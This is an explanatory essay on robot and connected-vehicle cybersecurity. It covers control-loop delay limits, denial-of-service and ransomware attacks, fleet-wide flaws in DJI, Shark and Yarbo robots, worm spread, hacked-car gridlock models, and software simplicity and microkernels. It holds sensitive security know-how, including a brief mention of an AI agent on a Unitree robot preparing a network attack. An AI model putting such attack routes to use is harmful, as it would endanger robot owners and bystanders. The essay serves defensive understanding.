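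The boundary between shrinking and growing swings lies where the cart swings by the same amount for ever. Such a motion has the form x = sin(ωt), where ω sets how fast it repeats. Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), and the equation requires this to equal −K sin(ωt − ωd). The two sides match when ωd = π/2 and ω = K, so the loop is stable only if

K × d < π/2 ≈ 1.571

For K = 10 per second, the delay must stay below about 0.157 seconds. At that limit, the measurements are a quarter of a swing old, and the controller pushes hardest just as the cart crosses the line, when it shouldn't push at all. Since only the product of K and the delay matters, an intruder could make the robot more vulnerable to delay by tampering with its settings. Doubling K, for example, would cut the tolerable delay to about 0.079 seconds.

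Real robots are more complicated than the cart in the equation, so the cart's 0.157-second limit shouldn't be applied to them. A motor can't change a joint's speed instantly, the joints affect one another, and the delay varies from message to message. Designers can also write controllers that predict where the machine will be when a correction takes effect. But a walking robot tends to fall without correction, so its error grows while a late correction is on the way.

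Bonaci and colleagues measured how delay affects a person controlling a robot. They report that the block task took about five times as long on average when they delayed both the students' commands and the information coming back from the Raven. They give times for only three students, whose average rose even more, from 46 seconds without a delay to 310 seconds with one. One of the three took 33 seconds without a delay and 745 seconds when the delay varied between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds.

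The Raven's arms did not swing more and more widely, although these delays were well above the cart's limit. The loops that control its joints run 1,000 times per second on the robot's own computer, so the network attack disrupted only the loop that passed through the student, who could slow down and wait to see the result of each movement. An operator who does this lowers K in the equation, which an automatic controller with a fixed gain can't do.

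An attacker can delay messages without intercepting them. In *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems* (2015), Bonaci, Yan and colleagues flooded the Raven's network with junk traffic while six students moved small plastic cylinders onto pegs. Under the heaviest attack that still left the robot usable, average movement times rose by 32% to 65%, depending on the task. The study also reports a tenfold fall in an "index of performance", but the movement times are a better guide to what the students experienced. The index measures how steeply the time rises with the difficulty of the movement, and the team calculated it after discarding every result more than half a standard deviation slower than the average. Encryption and authentication don't prevent this kind of attack, because the junk traffic only has to fill the connection.

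Ransomware locks the owner out of a robot for as long as the attacker likes. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) describes Akerbeltz, a prototype meant to push manufacturers to take security more seriously. The paper leaves out the code and the details of how the prototype works, which is responsible but makes the result hard for others to check.

Unplanned downtime can cost as much as $20,000 in lost profit per minute, according to a vice president of the robot maker FANUC quoted by Quarta and colleagues. At that rate, a ransom of $1 million equals the profit lost in 50 minutes. A criminal could therefore make money by stopping robots, and would have little reason to make them hit anyone.

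### When stopping is dangerous

Switching off a hacked robot works if the robot has a safe state, a condition in which it can do no harm, such as standing still with its motors off. A factory arm usually comes close to having one, as long as its brakes hold it up when the power fails. The Raven surgical robot has such brakes on the three main joints of each arm, but stopping a surgical robot during an operation leaves the patient with an unfinished procedure.

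Bonaci and colleagues used the Raven's emergency stop to attack it. The robot halts itself when it receives a command that would move it too fast or into a forbidden area. By repeatedly triggering this stop, which worked as its designers intended, the team made the robot impossible to operate.

Cutting the power to a robot that balances or flies can itself cause injury. A legged robot that loses power while walking may fall. If the centre of mass of a 50 kg robot drops by 0.4 metres, the fall releases about 196 joules, close to the 225 joules that Sabouri calculated for a robot of that weight running at 3 metres per second. If a multirotor drone's motors stop at 30 metres, it hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at roughly 87 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. A self-driving car can also create a danger by stopping, for example on a level crossing or in the path of an ambulance.

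All of these machines have a safer option than switching off. The legged robot can lie down, the drone can land and the car can pull over. But each manoeuvre takes time and needs working motors, reliable sensor data and software that the intruder doesn't control. If the intruder has taken over the only computer that can land the drone, the operator has to choose between leaving it in the air under the intruder's control and letting it drop.

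The designer also has to decide who may trigger a stop. A stop command that the robot accepts from anyone is useful in an accident, but an attacker can send it too, as with the Vision 60 robots whose emergency stop was open to anyone on their Wi-Fi network. A physical button that cuts the motor power avoids this problem, but to press it, someone has to approach a robot that may be swinging its arms.

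### Spying and attacks on other computers

A hacked robot can also do harm without touching anyone. A security laboratory working with the consumer organisation Which? found a flaw in the Enabot Ebo Air, a small home robot, that let an attacker drive it around, record video and speak through it without the owner knowing. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* calls the result a mobile surveillance device. Unlike a fixed camera, it can follow people into the next room. Malware could make such spying last. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that hidden software on a Unitree robot could send out data while preventing the owner from installing new firmware. A short paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues makes more cautious claims about what the G1 sends to outside servers by itself than his longer study of the robot does. The messages they captured, one every five minutes,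 contained battery levels, joint readings and lists of running programs. They thought the robot could also be used to send out sound and video but could not confirm that it did. The AI agent on the G1 prepared its attack from a connection that the manufacturer's servers already trusted, and the team held back the final step for ethical reasons. An intruder could use the same approach against the computers of the office or hospital where a robot works.

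### Injuries so far

The research literature documents no case in which someone maliciously hacked a robot and injured a person with it. Such an attack could have been mistaken for a malfunction, since an investigator would need the robot's records to tell the two apart.

Robots have injured people by accident, however. Xu Zikai, one of the Darknavy researchers, told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and mentioned a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. That December, a G1 kicked an engineer during a motion test, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which a Unitree humanoid performing martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked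 a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth.

The museum robot was performing the kind of movement it was there to demonstrate. An intruder could have caused the same injury by starting a kick when a child was within reach, without rewriting the motion controller or exceeding a speed limit. A check that each command is one the robot normally accepts would not have stopped the kick. Preventing the injury would have required a robot that detected the child and rejected the command, or one too weak to do much damage.

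The staged attacks are weaker evidence of how badly a person would be hurt, because the published accounts don't give the force of the blows. Researchers could measure that force by having the robot strike a force sensor instead of a mannequin. They could then compare the result with the standard that Quarta and colleagues cite for collaborative arms, which sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body.

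Attackers have already damaged or disrupted other industrial machinery. Bonaci and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a worm widely blamed for ruining a significant share of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Quarta and colleagues cite a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left its operators unable to shut down a blast furnace.

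## Why does connecting robots raise the stakes?

A hacked lawn mower can injure whoever is in its garden. If the same flaw lets an intruder control 10,000 mowers, people could be hurt in thousands of gardens in one afternoon, and the manufacturer and emergency services would have to respond to them all at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many machines fail together for one shared reason. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when two speed sensors take their firmware from one update server.

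### How one flaw reaches many machines

A flaw can reach a whole fleet through a cloud service, software, or keys that the robots share, or through contact between one robot and the next.

An intruder who gets into a shared cloud service can reach every robot connected to it without going near any of them. The service may not belong to the robots' manufacturer. When a backdoor in an older Unitree robot became public in 2025, Unitree said hackers had stolen the management key of another company's cloud service and used it to change programs on customers' robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

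Robots that run the same software can share its flaws even if they don't share a server. The command injection flaw in Universal Robots' arms was in every version of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1, so unrelated factories had the same weakness. Robots with different keys can also share a weakness if the keys are generated the same way. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* covers four models and three series of Ecovacs vacuums whose Wi-Fi keys were predictable. One rule produced all the keys, so anyone who knew it could work them out.

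Through flaws like the Unitree Bluetooth ones, an infected robot can infect others that come within range, without a shared server or an internet connection.

How an attack reaches the robots also affects how it can be fixed. Fixing a cloud service protects every robot at once, as Unitree's fix did, but a patch for the robots' own software protects each robot only once its owner installs it, as TechRadar notes about Universal Robots. If the attack is a worm, someone also has to clean infected robots faster than they infect others.

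### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose that a company has 10,000 robots, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of falling to an intruder. If the break-ins are independent, the company should expect 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 of them a year. The number will vary, and the usual measure of its variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For n independent robots, each with probability p, it is

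√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2

Most years would bring between 7 and 13 break-ins. The chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

Now suppose that all the robots depend on one server, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of falling to an intruder, and that whoever controls it controls the fleet. Each robot faces the same risk as before, and the average is still 10 a year. But the company never loses 10 robots. In any year it has a 999-in-1,000 chance of losing none and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all 10,000. The standard deviation is

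10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316

which is 100 times as large.

One loss of 10,000 robots and a thousand losses of 10 contribute equally to the average, but they are rarely equal for the people who depend on the robots. A company with 30 spares can replace 10 robots without most customers noticing, but those spares make almost no difference when all 10,000 are out of action.

The company's own experience can mislead it too. Over ten years, the fleet with independent risks will suffer about 100 break-ins, and its managers will learn from them. The fleet with the single server has a 99% chance of suffering none (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990), so it will probably have the better record even though it is more dangerous.

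Most real fleets have both independent and shared risks, and even a small shared risk makes losses much more variable. If only 1% of each robot's risk comes from the server, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1 in 100,000 a year. The standard deviation is then about 32, still ten times what it would be with independent risks alone.

### Three fleets open to strangers

In 2026, researchers found three fleets in which access to one robot, or to what it contained, gave access to the others.

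Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-home rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that about 7,000 vacuums responded when his program connected with the digital token for his own. The vacuums used MQTT, a messaging system in which devices publish to topics on a central server, much as ROS nodes publish to topics inside a robot. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's server checked that users had a valid token but didn't restrict whose topics they could read.

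In a demonstration on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. One was a Romo vacuum that a Verge journalist had been reviewing. Using its serial number, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for storing its maps on the robot rather than in the cloud, but local storage didn't protect the floor plan, because the robot would send it to a stranger. Azdoufal says he could previously drive the vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, which he tried with a friend, but DJI had blocked this by the day of the demonstration.

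About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was solved, but its first repair, on 8 February, hadn't covered all its servers. The company completed the work on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal could reach no robots at all, including his own. DJI said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, it reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, though outsiders have only DJI's own investigation to rely on. DroneXL wrote on 17 February that at least one other flaw was still open, and DJI's later statement doesn't mention it.

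The flaw in Shark's vacuums, which let an attacker use one robot's certificate to send commands to others, exposed a much larger fleet. Its discoverer, tokay0, watched one region (a group of data centres) of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those vacuums replied in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands (*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, from Tom's Hardware, gives both figures). He tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought, and showed that an intruder could gain root access to them. The flaw also exposed stored home maps, Wi-Fi passwords and, on models with a camera, live video. A certificate worked only in its own region, which limited the attack, but one region could hold more than a million robots.

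tokay0 reported the problem on 1 March. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, gives 20 July as the date of the repair, by which time tokay0 had already published his findings. Since SharkNinja made the change on its own servers and owners had nothing to install, the 20 weeks' delay was entirely the company's. Rogerson also quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, who thinks each weakness might have looked limited by itself. A tester who examined only the hardware would have found a way to break into a vacuum on the workbench, which sounds minor, and could have missed its effect on all the others.

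Yarbo's 90 kg robots, which mow grass or blow snow depending on the attachment, can do more harm than a vacuum. Makris discovered that they shared a root password. He was tracking more than 11,000 of them when he demonstrated the flaws to the journalist Hollister (2026), who describes the demonstration in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*. WFMD puts the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000. Makris, who was in Germany, took over a mower while it was working in New York state. He could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations, and Hollister used this information to visit two owners in California. At one of their homes, Hollister lay down behind a mower with its blades switched off, and Makris reversed it onto his chest.

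Makris says an intruder could also cancel the mower's emergency stop after someone had pressed the red button. Hollister doesn't describe a test of this. If Makris is right, software could restore the motors' power after the button was pressed, so the button protected people from accidents but not from an attacker.

Owners could do little about these problems through the mower's settings. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a vulnerability record from the disclosure group AHA!, reports that the hidden remote-access service survived a factory reset and ordinary updates. Yarbo initially assured Makris that his robot was secure. After Makris went public on 7 May, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted the main findings in a statement from Yarbo (2026). The company said it had reset the root passwords and temporarily disabled the remote connections. With firmware 3.13.11, Yarbo replaced the shared connection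 keys with separate ones for each robot and restricted users to robots they owned or had permission to use.

Giving each mower its own key makes a break-in on one less likely to expose the rest of the fleet, even if no single mower is much harder to break into. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) criticised Yarbo for keeping a remote-access tunnel that owners could not refuse. According to The Verge (2026), Yarbo has since promised to remove it by default.

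An attacker who controls a cloud service may be able to change a robot's behaviour without altering the robot's own software. Azdoufal also gained access to what seemed to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko toy robots, along with 13 million conversations, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). He changed what one journalist's toy said to her, and told The Verge that an attacker could do the same to all the toys at once. This is plausible because they all relied on the same service, but he tried it on only one.

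### When one robot infects the next

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many other robots each infected robot infects before someone cleans it or disconnects it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases and call it the reproduction number, R. In its simplest form it is

R = c × d × b

where c is the number of vulnerable robots that an infected robot meets per day, d the number of days it stays infectious, and b the chance that it infects a robot it meets. Suppose an infected robot meets 5 vulnerable robots a day for 2 days and has a 15% chance of infecting each one. Then

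R = 5 × 2 × 0.15 = 1.5

and 10 infected robots produce 15 more, which produce 22 or 23 more. After ten rounds of this, which take 20 days at most, a single infection has grown to about 170 on average.

If the owner patches 40% of the fleet, only 3 of the 5 robots met each day are still vulnerable, so

R = 3 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.9

Ten infected robots now infect nine others, those nine infect about eight, and the worm eventually dies out. If it starts in a single robot, it infects about 10 on average, including that one. The worm dies out when R is below 1. To get there in this example, the owner has to patch just over a third of the robots, which also makes the unpatched ones safer. Finding and cleaning infected robots in one day instead of two would work even better, lowering R to 0.75 without any patching.

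These numbers are invented, and Laflamme's two-robot test is too small to provide real ones. The formula also assumes the patched robots are spread evenly. An owner who patches every robot in one warehouse and none in another has patched half the fleet, but R is still 1.5 in the second warehouse.

A worm can also die out early by chance. If each infected robot meets ten others and has a 15% chance of infecting each one, R is 1.5, but the worm still has about a 37% chance of dying out by itself. If a worm disappeared from a test fleet, researchers could not conclude that the next one would too.

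Connecting robots mainly raises c, the number of robots an infected robot contacts per day. A robot that spreads malware by Bluetooth can infect only the robots it passes, while one on a large network might reach 1,000 in a day. If it stays infected for two days at that rate, the worm grows if more than 1 in 2,000 attempts succeeds.

### Hacked cars in Manhattan

The harm can also rise abruptly with the number of machines an attacker stops. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates what would happen to Manhattan's traffic if hackers suddenly disabled many connected cars.

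The team first simulated a three-lane road on which each car followed standard equations for keeping its distance and changing lanes. They stopped some cars at random, to represent hacked ones, and let the others try to drive around them. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the simulations. These ranged from no hacked cars to nothing but hacked cars, so the percentage isn't a forecast. The more useful finding was that the outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road.

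The explanation is geometric. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because another car can't get between them. On a two-lane road 1 kilometre long, the chance that two randomly placed cars are that close is about 2.8%. With six stopped cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs that might block the road, and the chance that at least one does is

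1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶ ≈ 0.64

The paper gives this as about 60%. Six cars per kilometre of lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. The risk rises quickly because doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of pairs.

The team then applied the general version of this formula to a street map of Manhattan. They closed streets at random, with a probability that depended on each street's length and number of lanes, and checked which intersections were still connected. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces.

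Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's summary of the study, reports that if hackers stopped 10% of all cars on the road at rush hour, emergency vehicles could no longer get through quickly. Stopping 20% would break the city into small islands, and nobody could drive across town. If only 40% of cars were connected, hackers could reach that 20% by stopping half of them. The four largest manufacturers each account for about 10% of registered vehicles in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that if hackers used a flaw in one of these manufacturers' cars to disable them at rush hour, the chance of city-wide disruption would be more than 40%. If they disabled two manufacturers' cars, it would be more than 95%.

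These estimates assume that an attack reaches every car a manufacturer has on the road. But a manufacturer's 10% share of registrations includes old cars with no internet connection, so a hacker who found a flaw in the newer ones would stop fewer than 10%. The model also places the stopped cars at random and leaves them there, although drivers might push some aside. On the other hand, it leaves out collisions, and the street-map calculation ignores the queues that would form behind stopped cars even where a lane stayed open. The team found that the road formula closely matched the recorded positions of real drivers, but there has been no real attack to compare with the city results. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is. The exact percentages are uncertain, but a sharp threshold of some kind seems likely because the number of possible roadblocks grows much faster than the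 number of stopped cars.

As a remedy, Vivek and colleagues propose dividing the cars among separate networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the connected cars, a hacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city.

The same division would help the company with 10,000 robots. If it moved them from one server to 20, each with 500 robots and its own 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, the average number of robots hacked per year would stay at 10, and the standard deviation would fall from 316 to about 71. The chance of at least one break-in during the year would rise from 0.1% to about 2%, but each break-in would affect 500 robots instead of 10,000. This works only if the 20 servers are separate. If they all run the same software with the same mistake, an intruder who breaks into one can repeat the attack on the other 19.

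### Should fleets run different software?

Dan Geer and six other security specialists made the general case against shared software in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report on the dominance of Microsoft. They called this dominance a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Because most of the world's computers ran Windows, a worm that exploited one flaw could infect a large share of them, and each infected computer would then attack others. They wanted governments to limit any one operating system to half of the computers in government or in a critical industry.

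A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft published the report, and Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that worked for Microsoft, right after it appeared. Both sides had commercial interests, but these don't affect the logic of the report's argument.

A more serious objection is that diverse software costs more to secure. An owner with two kinds of robot needs staff who understand both, has to test and install two sets of updates, and must watch for flaws in two products. If the budget stays the same, each product gets less attention.

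Suppose the company with 10,000 robots buys half of them from a second manufacturer with separate software and servers, and that dividing its security staff doubles the yearly risk of losing each half, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It would then lose an average of 20 robots a year, twice as many as before. But if the two risks are independent, the chance of losing the whole fleet in one year falls from 1 in 1,000 to 0.002 × 0.002, or 1 in 250,000. This would probably be a bad choice for robot vacuums, since losing the second half of the fleet isn't much worse than losing the first. It looks much better for ambulances or a city's cars, where losing everything together is far more than twice as bad as losing half. A hospital with six robots can hardly buy six brands, so this kind of diversity is more realistic for a city or a whole industry than for a single owner.

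Robots from different companies can still have the same kind of flaw. DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo built different products, but all three failed to restrict each user or device to its own robots. Access to one company's fleet didn't give access to the other two, so an attacker would still have had to study each product separately. That work is a large part of the protection that diversity provides, and AI is making it easier. Azdoufal, who is not a security professional, got into DJI's Romo fleet with the help of a coding assistant.

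### Weapons that make the same mistake

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, extended the argument to warfare in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). When a soldier makes a mistake, another soldier in the same situation might well act differently, but autonomous weapons with identical software are likely to respond identically. A hack, a programming error or a situation the designers didn't foresee could therefore make an entire fleet attack the wrong targets. For this reason, Scharre judges such a weapon by how much damage it could do before a human regained control.

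The time it takes to stop faulty weapons matters as much as the number of weapons. If a flaw affects 100 armed drones that can each attack once every ten minutes, and their operators need an hour to stop them, the drones can carry out 600 attacks. If a person has to approve each attack, the same flaw may produce 600 bad requests, but the person has a chance to refuse each one. Scharre favours keeping people involved for this reason.

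People's judgements aren't fully independent either, since a whole unit may act on the same false report or bad order. Operators can refuse a bad request only if they recognise it. Quarta and colleagues made a factory arm's control screen show the motors as off when they were on. If an attacker could similarly falsify the displays at the drones' control stations, perhaps through an update server shared by the drones and stations, all the operators could see the same false targets and approve the attacks.

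## Are simpler systems really harder to hack?

When thousands of robots share the same software, one mistake in it can expose them all. The traditional advice for reducing mistakes is to keep the system simple. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this first among its eight principles for secure design. It calls the principle economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible.

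Their reason was that security mistakes are hard to notice. A robot's owner will notice a bug that stops it from connecting to Wi-Fi, but not one that lets a stranger in, because people don't normally try to break into their own robots. Finding such mistakes therefore requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to every part of a system, but stressed it most for the parts that protect it.

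In *A Plea for Simplicity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) went further and called complexity the worst enemy of security. He argued that every additional option, function, interface and interaction makes a system harder to analyse, and predicted that security would get worse as systems became more complex and more connected. Even thorough testing can't prove that no flaws are left. Schneier also wrote that beta testing, in which customers try a product before its release, can never uncover a security flaw, but a customer can find one by accident, as Azdoufal did when he tried to drive his vacuum with a games controller.

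### Why complexity should help attackers

Longer programs contain more mistakes. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines of code. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on the G1 and many other robots, had about 26 million lines at the time, so even the lowest rate implies 13,000 faults. At the same rate, a kernel of 9,000 lines would have four or five. Many faults are useless to an attacker, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

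A system with more interfaces also accepts more kinds of input, and each kind needs code that can handle malicious data. Schneier noted that macro viruses, which spread through documents, had made Word and Excel security risks, and that a rogue printer driver could compromise Windows NT. The G1 robot had the same kind of problem when its chatbot's file upload gave Laflamme a route to the motors.

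As a robot gains settings, the number of ways they can interact grows faster than anyone can check. Suppose a robot has 10 settings, such as remote video and voice control, that its owner can turn on or off independently. Each setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A robot with 30 settings has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per configuration, testing the first robot would take 17 minutes and testing the second would take 34 years.

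In *Words of Warning from a Cyber-Security Guru*, an interview from December 1999, Schneier said that the number of potential security flaws grows exponentially with complexity. The number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of settings, but the number of flaws may grow much more slowly, because a flaw can depend on just one or two settings. A robot with 10 on/off settings has 45 pairs of settings, and a robot with 30 has 435. If every flaw came from a pair, the second robot would have about ten times as many flaws as the first, although it has about a million times as many configurations.

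Isolation makes a system easier to check without removing any settings. If the 30 settings belong to three components with 10 settings each, and no component can affect another, a tester can check each component separately. This takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests instead of 1.07 billion.

Manufacturers have a financial reason to choose complex systems. Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero security team argues that mass production has made complex general-purpose processors so cheap that making one imitate a simple device often costs less than building the simple device (cited in Schneier, 2022, *Security and Cheap Complexity*). A robot that needs only a few functions may therefore run a full operating system, including parts its owner never uses.

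### Do size and complexity predict flaws?

If complexity causes security flaws, complex code should have more of them. Shin and Williams (2008), in *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, tested this on the part of Mozilla's software that runs JavaScript, using nine measures of complexity, such as the number of independent paths through a piece of code. The strongest correlation between any measure and security problems was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

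Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) followed with a larger study, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, which covered 34 releases of the Firefox browser, each with more than 2 million lines of code, and a version of the Linux kernel with more than 3 million. The team took 28 measures of each file's complexity, how much programmers had changed it and who had worked on it, then tested how well these measures identified files with known vulnerabilities.

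Models that combined all three kinds of measure found more than 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the others. Because vulnerable files are rare, even that error rate produces many false alarms, which limits the models' usefulness. In one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files, and fewer than 80 of those had a known vulnerability. An engineer inspecting one flagged file a day would need more than seven years to finish.

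Complexity was the weakest of the three kinds of measure. The team wanted a model to find at least 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging less than 25% of the rest. On Linux, models based on complexity measures alone never met this standard. On Firefox, they found most of the vulnerable files, but largely by flagging long ones. The 22% to 34% of files they flagged contained 74% to 85% of the code. Compared with choosing files at random, this reduced the code an inspector would have to read by at most 7%. A file's history was a better predictor. On Linux, the number of developers who had worked on a file was the only single measure that met the standard in more than half of the tests.

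The Firefox vulnerabilities were therefore spread roughly in proportion to the amount of code. This supports the claim that more code contains more mistakes, but not that tangled code is more dangerous than straightforward code of the same length. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier research on ordinary faults. When researchers controlled for code size, most of the measures in one standard set were no longer linked to faults.

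*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 measures of code on 224,533 functions, the small named units that make up a program. Of these, 6,062 had known vulnerabilities. The measures achieved an F1 score of 20%, compared with 4% for guessing. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, so a method that scores 20% might find one in five vulnerable functions and be right in one in five warnings. Counting the local variables in each function was enough to achieve more than 90% of that score. Since longer functions tend to have more variables, this too may be mostly an effect of size.

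However, when two programs have different authors, the shorter one isn't always safer. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions by human programmers and had three families of AI models write their own versions from the same descriptions. The AI versions had about half as many lines and branches. The researchers then ran an automated checker on all the functions, and the table gives the share with at least one security warning.

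| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, the shorter functions drew more warnings. For example, the checker found 14 possible path traversals in the human Java code and 3,738 in DeepSeek's. In C, which is common in firmware, the human code had the most high-severity warnings, with 13,565 compared with between 5,941 and 11,491 for the AI models. Qwen's figure for C is low partly because the checker couldn't read 16% of its functions. After Improta and colleagues controlled for size, no measure had a correlation above 0.21 with the number of warnings. A warning is not a confirmed vulnerability, and an AI model working from a short description may have left out some of what the original function did. Still, the study shows that a program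 half as long can draw more warnings from a security checker.

### What a smaller kernel would have prevented

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it includes the file system, the network software and the drivers that operate individual devices, so a mistake in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole computer. A microkernel contains only a few essential functions and runs the rest as separate programs, isolated from one another.

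Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have done in a hypothetical system that had all of Linux's functions but ran on seL4, a formally verified microkernel. They judged the damage to an imaginary, bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities lacked enough information to classify, which left 112.

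| Effect of the change in design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A microkernel prevents the attack | 33 | 29% |
| Only a formally verified microkernel prevents it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop one service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

The microkernel design would have prevented 40% of the attacks, and 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. One of these vulnerabilities was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, an attacker could send the driver data that overwrote part of the kernel's memory, and might then run any program with full privileges. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only the driver, which has little access to anything else.

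The hypothetical system does everything Linux does and might need as much code. It would be safer because most of that code would run with fewer privileges. The study therefore supports a smaller trusted computing base, but it didn't test the effect of removing functions.

The study also compares a real system, with decades of known flaws, to an imaginary one, without the new mistakes its programmers would make. The results depend on applications protecting themselves from the services they use, for example by encrypting their files, and the researchers concede that most existing applications don't. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Heiser, who helped develop seL4, drew a much stronger conclusion in the blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), where he called the use of Linux in safety-critical systems professional malpractice. A paper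 exercise can't justify that conclusion by itself, but the study's main result would hold even if the figures were fairly inaccurate.

The 17% of vulnerabilities that let an attacker stop only one service may be more serious in robots than in office computers. Biggs and colleagues count these as low severity, since losing the network for a while is usually a nuisance on an office computer. On a walking robot, the service could be the driver for the tilt sensor, and stopping it could make the robot fall. A microkernel would keep the attacker out of the motor controller, but the controller would still need a safe way to handle the loss of the sensor.

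More recent work divides Linux itself into isolated compartments. These designs usually have to trust the core of the kernel, which manages the compartments. *BULKHEAD* (2024) reports that about 5.8% of the Linux vulnerabilities found by Syzkaller, an automated testing tool, were in that core. Isolating everything else would leave those vulnerabilities in the part with the most power. An attacker who controls a compartment can also send malicious data to the core and make it break the isolation.

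### Flaws in code that nobody wrote

Many robots are insecure because a check is missing. The Vision 60's control page had no login, DJI's server didn't limit whose messages a user could read, and the HOBOT window cleaner accepted updates without a signature. Adding these checks takes more code, which can have flaws of its own. Checking signatures, for example, requires cryptographic software. But the robots would still be more secure with the checks than without them, so less code doesn't always mean better security.

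Old, simple machines can be defenceless. The original version of Modbus, a 1979 messaging protocol for industrial controllers, has no authentication, so a controller will act on a valid message from anyone who can send it one. The first generation of ROS also lacked authentication. These systems were often safe because outsiders couldn't reach them, but they lose that protection when someone connects them to the internet.

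This objection applies to a crude preference for small programs, but not to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Their list also includes complete mediation, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* define as checking every access to every object. A robot without a login is simpler, but it doesn't meet this requirement. To follow both principles, its designers would have to check every access and keep the checking code small.

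Removing code can also remove checks by accident. Debloating tools automatically cut the parts of a program that a particular user doesn't need. *Less is More*, a study of web applications, reports that debloating removed up to 71% of the code and up to 60% of the known vulnerabilities. But in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) carefully trimmed 11 programs by hand, compared eight such tools against the results, and found serious mistakes. By hand, they could remove 56% of the web server nginx, for example, if it only had to deliver fixed files.

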